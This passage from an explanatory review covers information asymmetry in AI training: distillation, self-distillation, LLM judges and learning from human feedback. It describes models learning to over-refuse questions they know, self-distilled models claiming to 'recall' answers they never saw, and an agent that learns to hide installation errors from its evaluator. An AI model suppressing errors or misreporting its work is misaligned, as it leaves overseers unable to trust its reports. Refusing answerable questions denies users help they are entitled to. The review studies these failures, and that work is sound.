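which is the amount of information that $E$ still contains about the answer once $M$ is known. In the billing example, suppose that half of all shops round down and the main agent knows which rule this shop uses. If its brief omits the rule and the subagent has no other evidence, the subagent can only give each rule a probability of one half. The omission costs one bit, the information in a single yes-or-no answer.

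The limit compares a team with an ideal decision-maker, but a real language model may overlook a fact in a long document that a team would catch. In HiddenBench, GPT-4.1 teams that disclosed everything chose correctly 96.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a single GPT-4.1 agent with the same facts. A reviewer that reads the same material can therefore correct mistakes in reasoning, even though it adds no evidence. A reviewer that also runs a test does add evidence, which can lead to better decisions than an ideal decision-maker could make from the original material alone.

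The calculation counts everything the last agent can see, including files it reads itself. A brief can therefore preserve the whole bit without stating the rule if it names the file with the pricing notes and the subagent opens that file.

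## Teacher models that know more than their students

A model can learn from another model's behaviour as well as from its messages. In distillation, a student model trains to imitate a teacher model's predictions. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, describe its original use: a large group of networks is accurate but too slow for a product, so engineers train a simpler network to copy it. For each training example, the student minimises

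$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(y,f_s(x))+\lambda\,\ell(s,f_s(x)),$$

where $f_s(x)$ is its prediction for input $x$, $y$ is the correct label, $s$ is the teacher's prediction, $\ell$ measures the error, and $\lambda$ sets how much the student imitates. The teacher's prediction carries more information than the label. For a photo labelled "fox", the teacher might give 80% to fox, 15% to dog and 5% to cat, so the student also learns that this fox looks more like a dog than a cat.

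In ordinary distillation, the teacher and student models see the same input. Vapnik and Vashist proposed in 2009 that a teacher could also supply privileged information, which the student will not have when it acts. For example, a student must decide from a biopsy image whether tissue is cancerous, but during training each image comes with an oncologist's report. Lopez-Paz and colleagues train a teacher on the reports, then distil it into a student that sees only the images.

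Such help can greatly reduce the number of examples a student needs. With $n$ examples, the upper bound on a student's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ in difficult problems and $1/n$ in easy ones, so a thousand examples in an easy problem can reduce the bound as much as a million in a difficult one. A good teacher can bring a problem closer to the easy case by showing which examples are hard, so that the student can concentrate on the rest.

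The biopsy example is a favourable case for distillation because the oncologist wrote the report from the same image, so whatever led to the report is probably visible to the student too. Distillation works less well when the teacher acts on information that the student cannot infer from its input.

### The best student averages its teacher

Suppose a coin lies under a cup. The teacher can see it and names its face. The student cannot see it but trains to match the teacher's answers, half of which are "heads". If the student gives "heads" a probability of $p$, its average loss in bits is

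$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac1p+\tfrac12\log_2\frac1{1-p}.$$

The loss is lowest at $p=\tfrac12$, where it is exactly one bit. A student that outputs "heads" 90% of the time has a loss of about 1.74 bits. More training or a larger network cannot bring the loss below one bit, because the student has no evidence about the coin.

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove the general result. Let $z$ be what the student sees, $R$ the hidden information, and $q(a\mid z,R)$ the probability that the teacher takes action $a$. The best student averages the teacher's behaviour over everything the hidden information might be:

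$$p^\star(a\mid z)=\mathbb{E}_{R\mid z}\big[q(a\mid z,R)\big].$$

The proof splits the loss of any student $p$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{R\mid z}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big]=I(A;R\mid Z=z)+\mathrm{KL}(p^\star\,\|\,p).$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. Training can reduce the second part to zero, but it cannot change the first part, the imitation gap, which is the conditional mutual information between the teacher's action $A$ and the hidden information. The same kind of quantity measured the loss from leaving a fact out of a subagent's brief.

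The gap between teacher and student depends on what the teacher's actions reveal rather than how much information it has. A student that can't see the coin could perfectly copy a teacher that sees it but always answers "I can't tell". If the teacher always names the face instead, the student never learns to answer "I can't tell", so it guesses a face and states it as if it could see the coin.

Hossain and colleagues limit their claim in two ways. First, the formula describes an exact version of the loss, while their training caps how much each possible token (a word or part of a word) can contribute. Second, when the hidden information is the solution to a maths problem, a strong enough student could work it out from the problem alone. Whether information is hidden in the relevant sense therefore depends on the student's ability as well as its input.

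### The imitation gap in reinforcement learning

In the coin example, averaging only makes the student less accurate. For an agent whose actions have consequences, it can be worse than having no teacher. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* with a game called Poisoned Doors. They call the difference between the two policies the "imitation gap". In the four-door version of the game, the first door opens only with a code and hides 1 point. The other three hide 2, −2 and −2 points, in an order that changes every game.

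The teacher knows where the 2 points are and always opens that door. A student that imitates it learns to choose at random among the three unlocked doors, for an average of

$$\frac{2-2-2}{3}=-\frac23.$$

Without a teacher, the student could have learned the code, which never changes, and scored 1 every time. Learning from rewards after imitating the teacher does not easily fix this. The student has to unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance, which is practically impossible if the code is long.

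In another of their examples, an agent that can see only the squares next to it starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. It should walk to one end and turn back if the goal is not there. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it, left in half of the games and right in the other half. Its student therefore steps left or right at random until an end comes into view, and does not learn to search because the teacher never demonstrates searching.

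Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, has the student imitate only where it can. During training, an auxiliary network tries to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations. The training loss in state $s$ is

$$w(s)\,L_{\text{imitate}}+(1-w(s))\,L_{\text{reward}},$$

where the weight $w(s)$ is close to 1 if the auxiliary network predicts the teacher well and close to 0 if it does not. In the corridor, the student would imitate the teacher near the ends and learn from rewards in the middle. ADVISOR outperformed imitation alone, rewards alone and fixed combinations of the two on a range of navigation and grid tasks. It does need a reward to fall back on. In a two-dimensional version of the corridor, students also learned more from teachers whose view was closest to their own, even though those teachers saw less.

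### One model as both teacher and student

In 2026, researchers began to train language models with a method that creates an information asymmetry on purpose. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of this method, on-policy self-distillation, explain how it works:

1. The student receives a maths problem and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher is the same model, but it also receives a reference solution. It writes nothing. At each point in the student's attempt, it gives its probabilities for the next token.
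3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher is no more capable than the student but has more information, so the method doesn't need a larger model. The student gets feedback on every token instead of a single reward at the end.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much this information helps. They cut off students' attempts partway and let the model continue them with or without extra material. The table shows the percentage of the time it reached the correct answer, for models with 1.7 billion (1.7B) and 4 billion (4B) parameters.

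| Extra material | Failed attempts, 1.7B | Failed attempts, 4B | Correct attempts, 1.7B | Correct attempts, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 77 | 67 | 99 | 99 |
| Final answer only | 61 | 59 | 98 | 98 |
| Solution to another problem | 32 | 37 | 91 | 93 |
| None (the student) | 37 | 50 | 95 | 97 |

At 1.7B, the informed teacher recovered from 77% of failed attempts, while the student recovered from 37%. Giving the teacher an unrelated solution did not help, so its advantage came from the content of the reference solution. The teacher had almost no advantage on attempts that were already heading for the right answer. Its advantage is thus largest where the student is least able to follow it, and about 70% of the training is on attempts that never reach a verified answer.

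Self-distillation raised average scores on three mathematics competitions by 3.05 points for a 1.7B-parameter model, 1.98 for a 4B model and 0.14 for an 8B model. Hossain and colleagues attribute the decline to the reference adding less as the student gets stronger. The length of training also matters. With four times as many training problems, self-distillation scored 2.16 points above the untrained 8B model. But in separate experiments, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *DAPD*) also found that the gain nearly disappeared with scale, falling from 5.19 points at 1.7B to at most 0.28 between 8B and 32B.

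### Supervising verified attempts

Hossain and colleagues' remedy, OASIS, trains only on attempts that reached the right answer. The student writes eight attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and the teacher scores the shortest correct attempt. The teacher receives another of the student's attempts, usually one that failed the check, instead of a reference solution.

OASIS gained 3.64, 3.84 and 3.19 points at the three model sizes, so its benefit persisted at 8B. Reinforcement learning with the same answer checker gained at most 0.60, which suggests that checking answers alone is not enough. However, when self-distillation had the larger training budget, OASIS led by only 0.10 points at 4B and 1.03 at 8B. OASIS used about a quarter as many training problems and no written solutions, but it had to generate four times as many attempts. The main results come from single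 training runs on one model family, Qwen3.

A teacher can help even when it has been shown a failed attempt. Its predictions on correct attempts barely depended on what it had read. Much of the difference between teacher and student came from the format of their prompts. At 1.7B, the content of the reference accounted for only 29.6% of the difference. Correct attempts also show the student how to finish, while most failed ones ran out of space before giving an answer. OASIS therefore seems to work by keeping the teacher's private information out of the training, not by passing it on more effectively.

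By contrast, Robert and Qader report that Armandpour and colleagues found distillation useful mainly on erroneous attempts, with the teacher adding little but noise when the student was already on the right track. Both findings can be true if failed attempts contain the most useful corrections and also the most corrections that the student cannot reproduce. In that case, discarding all failed attempts is crude, and a better method would separate the two kinds of correction within each attempt.

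### How students learn unsupported confidence

A student trained by an informed teacher may write as if it could also see the teacher's reference. Wu and colleagues describe a self-distilled model that failed to derive the answer to a competition problem about a torus and a sphere. It then wrote "I recall that the answer is likely 36/7", although its prompt contained no answer, and submitted 43. The correct answer was 127.

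During self-distillation, such unsupported claims rose from 13 to 37 per 10,000 answers, averaged over five model sizes, while the average competition score fell from 59.56 to 53.24. The claims are still too rare to explain most of that fall, but they are probably the most visible sign of a wider change in how the models reason.

Robert and Qader describe a likely mechanism. A teacher that has been given the answer doesn't need to stop and reconsider, so it gives low probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student learns to avoid these words too, although it still needs to reconsider. One study in their review found that informed teachers reduced the scores of models trained for long reasoning by up to 17%.

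This is consistent with the averaging result, which predicts a student at least as uncertain as its teacher. Averaging adds uncertainty only about what varies with the hidden information. In the coin example, the student chooses between "heads" and "tails" at random but sounds confident, because the teacher sounded confident whichever face was up. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments at 1.7B, self-distilled students became less certain about their next token than students trained with OASIS.

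A model's average score can also rise while it solves fewer problems over repeated tries. Robert and Qader cite an experiment in which self-distillation raised an 8B model's success rate on a single try from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 tries from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model had become more reliable at its usual approach but less likely to find a different one.

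### Matching the information

Wu and colleagues tried to remove the asymmetry instead of selecting attempts. They kept the informed teacher but also gave the student a complete solution during training, the same attempt whose tokens it was predicting. Late in training, this version made 45% fewer unsupported claims than ordinary self-distillation, and its average score was 6.22 points higher.

A model that can read a solution during training must still work without one afterwards. The full method, Dual-Anchored Policy Distillation (DAPD), therefore compares the model's predictions in three situations: with no solution, with the other solution, and with the very solution it is predicting. It combines three kinds of training:

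- Predictions with no solution move towards those with the other solution, as in ordinary self-distillation.
- Predictions with the model's own solution move towards those with the other solution. Both sides have a complete solution to read.
- Predictions with the model's own solution move towards those with no solution, which links the informed versions to the situation the model will face in use.

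DAPD applies all three to the student's attempt and to the reference solution, so each can guide the other. Late in training, it made 73% fewer unsupported claims than ordinary self-distillation. It still outscored the untrained models at larger sizes, by 2.41 points at 8B and 3.06 at 32B.

The information is only loosely matched, since one side reads the reference and the other reads the attempt. DAPD also keeps the original mismatched comparison as one of its three parts. Matching is not enough by itself. In *DOPD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a larger teacher and its student the same hints during training and found smaller gains than with no hints. The student adapted to having the hints instead of learning to do without them.

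### What to show the teacher

Yu and colleagues' own method uses the hints to find out what the student can learn. For each token $y_n$ in the student's attempt, it compares the two models when both have read the hints $h$:

$$\mathcal{A}_n=\big|\log\Pi_T(y_n\mid x,h,y_{<n})-\log\Pi_S(y_n\mid x,h,y_{<n})\big|,$$

where $\Pi_T$ and $\Pi_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, $x$ is the problem and $y_{<n}$ is the attempt so far. If the models still disagree, missing information cannot be the reason, so the difference probably reflects ability. The method imitates the teacher most strongly where this difference is large and the teacher is the more confident of the two. Elsewhere, it imitates more weakly or uses the student's own informed predictions as the target.

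The choice of information made a large difference when an 8B model taught a 1.7B student. The table gives scores on two general tests, where the student started at 60.4 and 35.4.

| Information given during training | C-Eval | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Hints for each step, with the working | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| Hints for each step, without the working | 71.3 | 49.8 |
| Summarised hints | 65.8 | 43.6 |
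| None | 63.0 | 39.4 |

Showing the model the final answer was worse than showing it nothing. Hints that outlined the steps but left the working to the model were best by a wide margin. A student can learn to plan the steps of a solution, but not to know an answer before working it out. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, wrote the hints, so their quality may explain part of the gain.

Robert and Qader propose a general rule that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it when it has to act. In a successful case they take from self-driving cars, the teacher sees an exact layout of the scene, and the student can recover that layout from camera images. The reference solution, the standard choice in self-distillation, often fails this test. In one comparison they cite, a critique that rewrote only the wrong steps of the student's attempt did 5.27 points better than a reference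 solution. The reference solution changed the teacher's predictions everywhere, even at steps the student had got right.

The rule fits the coin, the corridor and the biopsy image, but it is hard to apply in advance because nobody can simply look up what a student could reconstruct. In one study, the same information harmed models trained for long reasoning but helped ordinary instruction-following ones. Robert and Qader caution that most of this research consists of recent preprints on small models from a single family. A mathematics competition may have only thirty questions, so a three-point gain on a single test is usually noise.

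### Fine-tuning on facts the student does not know

Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example questions and answers, can create the same asymmetry without a teacher model, because whoever wrote the answers knew facts that the student may not. Suppose the examples ask where a thousand obscure people were born, and each answer names a town. Nothing in the questions reveals the towns, so until the student memorises the individual answers, the best it can do is give each town a probability equal to its frequency in such answers. It also learns to name a town when asked about an unfamiliar person, since "I don't know" never appears as an answer, just as it never appears in the coin game.

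Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect in 2024 by varying how many fine-tuning questions had answers the model did not already know. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it eventually memorised the unfamiliar facts, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including ones it could have answered before, and the increase was roughly proportional to the number of unfamiliar facts learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because the model had learned few of those facts by then.

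These experiments used short factual questions and one model, Google's PaLM 2-M, which is now several generations old, so the size of the effect may be different for current models or longer answers. The problem also depends on which answers the examples contain. If the answers to questions beyond the model's knowledge were "I don't know", the model could give them without needing facts it lacks, but someone would first have to find out what it knows.

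### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can also pass on a trait that is not visible in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-weight models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed a teacher to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, then trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the teacher's, even though it had never seen the instruction.

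Unlike the hidden coin, the hidden instruction is the same in every example, so the student has nothing to average over. The imitation gap is therefore zero, and the student can in principle match the teacher's numbers exactly. This does not explain why learning the numbers should also change the student's favourite animal.

A calculation suggests why the two models need a common origin. Suppose they start with the same weights (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a little training moves the teacher's by $\Delta_T$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to changes in the weights. One training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\Delta_S=\eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T$, so

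$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind. If the models started with different weights, their outputs would not differ by $J\Delta_T$ and the argument would fail. The researchers did not observe the effect when teacher and student had different base models. The calculation gives only the direction of a small step, so it doesn't show whether a trait will become noticeable. It also applies less directly to the animal experiments, where an instruction changed the teacher's behaviour but not its weights.

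Nief and colleagues found that transmission is fragile even between copies of one model. It occurred when they used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the addition's rank, which limits how many independent changes it can make. Before training, the student named a wolf in 8.9% of its replies. After training with a teacher given a preference for wolves, it did so in 50.4% of replies at rank 32, but in only 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. They did not find the effect in Llama 3.1.

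They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. This may be too strong, because Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They trained those models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method. But the results show that a shared base model is not enough for a trait to pass to the student.

Reading the training data would not have revealed the preference, since the data contained only numbers. Comparing the data with the student's own predictions reveals more. Nief and colleagues cite a study in which the effect disappeared when researchers left out the tokens where the teacher and student would have predicted different digits. This comparison requires access to both models, or at least their predictions.

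Testing the student afterwards can also miss the trait. Nief and colleagues trained a student with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that called it ChatGPT. Under that prompt, the student named a wolf in up to 97.9% of replies. At the same rank, it did so in only 0.9% of replies under the model's usual prompt, which calls it Qwen. Testing only under the usual prompt would have suggested that the student liked wolves less than before training.

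## Judges and supervisors that rule on partial information

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to teach a model to say "I don't know", with a judge's verdicts as the reward. Ideally, the model would learn to abstain only when it would probably be wrong, but the judge usually sees only the question and the answer. If the judge rejects a correct answer because its confidence in the fact is too low, the model may learn to abstain on questions it can answer correctly.

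In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied this effect in 814 training runs with two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each run, a model trained on 750 short factual questions and then answered about 750 new ones. It earned 1 point if the judge accepted its answer, 0 if the judge rejected it, and 0.5 for "I don't know". If the judge accepts an answer with probability $q$, answering earns $q$ points on average, so the model should answer only when $q$ is above 0.5. If the judge is perfect, $q$ is the chance that the answer is right, but otherwise it also depends on the judge's mistakes.

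Most of the judges were open models about the size of the models they trained. Each estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and the researchers set the threshold for accepting it. With a threshold of 0.5, a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted about half of Llama's wrong answers, so Llama hardly learned to abstain. After this training, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with an answer key. The researchers therefore also tested stricter thresholds. This judge's strictest threshold was about 0.98, at which it accepted only about 35% of Llama's original answers.

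A judge this strict has to reject many correct answers, whatever it knows. About 83% of Llama's original answers were right on PopQA, the question set used in the experiments below. Even if every accepted answer is right, a judge that accepts 35% of them must reject at least

$$1-\frac{0.35}{0.83}\approx58\%$$

of the right ones. The judge's own confidence determines which ones it rejects.

### Twelve answers about former states

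Seventeen of the training questions asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the right capital for the Roman Republic, but the threshold for acceptance was higher.

Yue and Vance then asked Llama for the capitals of former states that had not appeared in training. Before training, it had named 187 of these capitals correctly. Afterwards, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187, including the capitals of the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, but it still named nearly all the capitals of present-day countries that it had named before. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the former states it had refused, so training had not erased those answers.

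The reward explains why Llama stopped answering the whole category. With one of 12 correct answers accepted, answering such questions earned about 0.08 points on average, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. The wording of each question showed that it concerned a former state, so Llama could also respond "I don't know" to new questions of this kind. Verdicts that followed no such pattern had little effect beyond the training questions. When a judge rewarded a particular wrong answer, the model memorised that answer for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new ones.

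To confirm the cause, the researchers copied a judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. When the grader was lenient enough to accept as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of the questions about capitals if the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% if the grader rejected them all. With a strict grader, Llama refused 31% with none of the 12 rejected, 85% with four rejected and 97% with all rejected, so four verdicts among 750 questions were enough to make it refuse most questions in a category it knew well.

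Llama's refusals also differed more sharply between groups of questions than the judge's rejections did. A strict judge based on OLMo-2-13B rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused to name 89% of the capitals it knew for former states, but only 5% of those it knew for present-day ones.

### Why overall scores and juries miss the loss

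Yue and Vance compared models trained by strict judges with models trained by an answer key that also rejected some correct answers at random. At the same abstention rate, both groups refused about the same number of questions they could have answered, 25.5 and 26.6 per 100. The judges changed which questions the models refused, which neither accuracy nor the abstention rate shows. For example, a model that refuses a quarter of the questions on every topic has the same abstention rate as one that refuses every question on a quarter of the topics.

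Training with a moderate threshold can look successful even when it teaches the model to withhold answers it knows. When the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama scored about as well on new questions as with the lenient threshold and gave only a third as many wrong answers. But it refused to give an average of 42% of the former-state capitals it knew. The five runs ranged from 10% to 68%, so the size of this loss is hard to predict.

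Using several judges does not help if they reject the same correct answers. A majority vote cancels mistakes that judges make independently, but when one judge rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. Yue and Vance trained Llama with a jury of five judges that accepted 35% of its answers. The jury rejected 10 of the 12 answers about former states, and Llama then refused to name 95% of the capitals it knew. Yet the jury was a good classifier by the usual measure, rating a right answer from Llama above a wrong one about 90% of the time. A more lenient jury would have rejected only four of the 12 answers, but the researchers did not train a model with it.

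Researchers usually validate judges by checking whether their scores correlate with human ratings. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is weak support because human ratings are often inconsistent, and that developers have adopted judges faster than anyone has tested them. A judge's scores could also correlate highly with sound ratings even if it nearly always rejects one category of cases.

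Developers could look for such categories before training. Yue and Vance recommend having the judge score the answers that the model gives most consistently, then counting the rejections by kind of question. In their data, judges rejected 75% of these answers about former states, compared with 39–46% overall. The categories must be narrow enough to expose such differences. Judges rejected only 18% of Llama's consistent and correct answers about capitals in general, because most of those questions concerned familiar countries, so that figure alone would not have revealed the problem with former states.

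### Rewarding the model's own majority answer

The judges in these experiments scored answers by their own confidence, although the aim was to teach the model when to trust its own confidence. Yue and Vance therefore tried a reward based on evidence of what the model knows. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer earned the point during training. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned anything. This method needs neither a judge nor a list of correct answers.

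The table shows Llama's results on PopQA. The score would be 100 if every answer were right and 50 if the model always said "I don't know".

| What scored the answers in training | Score on new questions | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Llama's own majority answer | 82.9 | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B judge, threshold of 0.5 | 81.7 | 0% |
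| Same judge, accepting 50% | 74.3 | 88% |
| Same judge, accepting 35% | 69.0 | 98% |
| Same judge, shown the correct answer | 85.9 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0% |

Across both models and three sets of questions, training with the majority answer gave scores on average within 0.2 points of training with the answer key. The gap was small partly because the models learned little, even from the answer key, about which of their new answers to trust. A grader's information about the correct answers fixed only about one new answer in a hundred. Training mainly taught the models to do in one attempt what they could already do by sampling 32 answers and abstaining when these disagreed.

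The method fails when a model is consistently wrong. On TriviaQA, another set of questions, an answer that Qwen2.5-7B gave in 20 of 32 samples was more likely to be wrong than right. An answer was right half the time only when it appeared in about 29 of 32 samples. The majority reward therefore taught the model to answer too often, and it scored 3.4 points lower than with a reward based on the answer key. Requiring 27 matching answers removed the gap, but finding the right threshold takes a sample of questions with known answers.

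The evidence comes from a single preprint on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and short factual questions, with two to six runs per condition. The effect also appeared on questions that were not about capitals. After training, Llama refused 83% of "In what country is X?" questions that it had previously answered correctly and consistently, compared with 42% when the rejections were random but equally strict. But in one attempt with a different task, the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories. It is therefore unclear how often the effect occurs in open-ended work such as writing or programming.

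### When the evaluator sees less than the agent

The judges above could see the model's whole output. An agent that runs commands on a computer does much of its work out of sight, and its evaluator may read only a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when such an agent learns from human feedback. During training, people compare two attempts at a task and choose the better one. An algorithm infers from their choices how much each outcome is worth, then trains the agent to produce valuable outcomes.

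Let $s$ be the full sequence of events in an attempt and $G(s)$ its return, or total reward. The standard algorithm assumes that a person prefers $s$ to $s'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(G(s)-G(s'))\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

so that better attempts usually win, and more reliably so when $\beta$ is large. This is an egocentric assumption built into the algorithm, because it treats the evaluator as if they had seen everything the agent saw. In fact, the evaluator sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log, and has a belief $B$ about which events could have produced it. They score the return they believe occurred:

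$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim B(\cdot\mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big].$$

Lang and colleagues prove that, if each sequence of events always produces the same observations, training maximises the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of the average of $G$.

In their main example, an agent installs the drivers for a graphics card and may then install CUDA, a program that needs them. It can install CUDA normally, so that the log shows either a success or an error. It can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. An evaluator who thinks the two are equally likely would value such a log at $0.5\times(-5)+0.5\times1=-2$.

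| What happened | True return | Log entry about CUDA | Return the evaluator believes occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | 11 | Success | 11 |
| Installation failed, error shown | −4 | Error | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −5 | None | −2 |
| The agent never tried | 1 | None | −2 |

If the installation succeeds half the time, an agent that shows its errors earns on average

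$$0.5\times11+0.5\times(-4)=3.5,$$

and the evaluator's estimate is the same. An agent that hides its errors earns only $0.5\times11+0.5\times(-5)=3$, but it appears to earn $0.5\times11+0.5\times(-2)=4.5$. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. It would do so as long as the evaluator gave less than a five-in-six chance that a silent log concealed a failure, because up to that point silence looks better than an error message.

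### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the evaluator's mistakes in each direction. For a policy $\pi$, let $\bar E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the return, counting other attempts as zero. Let $\bar E^-(\pi)$ be the corresponding average for underestimates. If $J(\pi)$ is the true average return and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ is the average the evaluator believes occurred, then

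$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi).$$

A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it increases both $\bar E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$, so that the agent looks better and the evaluator overestimates it more. A policy shows overjustification if it reduces both $\bar E^-$ and $J$, so that the agent corrects the evaluator's underestimate but performs worse as a result. In the CUDA example, hiding errors is deceptive inflation because it raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5 points and the apparent return from 3.5 to 4.5.

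The theorem compares a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ that looks best to the evaluator with a policy $\pi^*$ that is truly best. If $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ is not truly best and $\pi^*$ does not look best, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$. Under these assumptions, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$ than $\pi^*$. By the equation above, $\bar E^+-\bar E^-$ must then be larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower $J$ is overjustification.

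An evaluator who becomes more suspicious can replace one failure with the other. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the agent should install the drivers and stop, for a return of 1. The evaluator now thinks a silent log has a 90% chance of concealing a failure, and therefore values stopping at $0.9\times(-5)+0.1\times1=-4.4$. The evaluator correctly values trying openly at $0.1\times11+0.9\times(-4)=-2.5$. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because stopping quietly would look like a cover-up. This failure, called overjustification, lowers the expected return by 3.5 points per attempt.

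"Deceptive" here describes the effect on the evaluator and does not imply intent. Training rewards the agent for suppressing error messages whether or not the agent models what the evaluator will conclude from a log with no errors. The theorem also does not give the size of the loss.

The evaluator in the first CUDA example is wrong because they don't update their belief to match the agent's behaviour. Once the agent always attempts the installation and suppresses errors, every silent log means a hidden failure, but the evaluator still puts the chance of one at only 50%. Lang and colleagues show that the problem would disappear if the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy, understood the environment and reasoned perfectly, because their judgements would then be right on average, but they call this case unrealistic.

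### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Even when the evaluator cannot know the agent's policy, the training algorithm can account for what the evaluator does not know. It does this by looking for returns that explain the evaluator's choices when averaged over the evaluator's beliefs. In the first CUDA example, the algorithm would treat the score of −2 for a silent log as an average of the value of a hidden failure and the value of not trying, rather than as the value of a hidden failure alone.

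Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the algorithm knew exactly. In four versions of their examples, standard training never found the best policy, while the corrected training found it in three. In one of those three, it succeeded by luck, because the feedback did not determine the answer.

Even unlimited feedback may be consistent with several possible returns. Suppose the evaluator cannot tell from a successful log whether the agent would have suppressed an error, and thinks both equally likely. The true return is 11 either way. An algorithm that assigned 111 to success with suppression and −89 to success without it would predict the same choices, because the average is still 11. An agent trained on those returns would suppress errors. This is why the corrected training still failed in the first CUDA example.

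In general, the returns $\tilde G$ that fit the feedback are

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad G'\in\ker\mathbf{B}\cap\operatorname{im}\mathbf{\Gamma},$$

where $c$ is a constant that does not affect which policy is best. The condition on $G'$ has two parts. It must average to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation ($\ker\mathbf{B}$), and it must be a sum of rewards for individual states ($\operatorname{im}\mathbf{\Gamma}$). Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity.

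The second condition sometimes removes the ambiguity completely. In another of their examples, an agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a mathematical library. A silent log could mean that it installed NumPy or did not try. But the rewards for the states the agent visits when it does not try also appear in logs with only one explanation. The algorithm can use those logs to work out the return for not trying, then subtract its contribution from the score for the silent log. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

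A real evaluator does not have a belief about every file on a computer, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only the evaluator's expectations about the features that matter to the evaluator. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that the return is linear in these features. Each hidden error might subtract a fixed amount, for example. Where ambiguity remains, the paper suggests studying ways to choose among the possible returns, perhaps using prior knowledge of what people value. Few people would value a success at 111 when error messages are suppressed and at −89 when they are not, so this knowledge could rule out the example above. The agent's behaviour would then depend on an assumption about people that their feedback cannot test.

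An evaluator could avoid some of this guesswork by asking the agent about what the log leaves out, but only if the evaluator could check the answers against what the agent knows.

### What a judge needs to see

It may be simpler to give the evaluator the missing evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much this helps language-model judges by running the same judges with and without the material an output had to be consistent with, such as the article being summarized.

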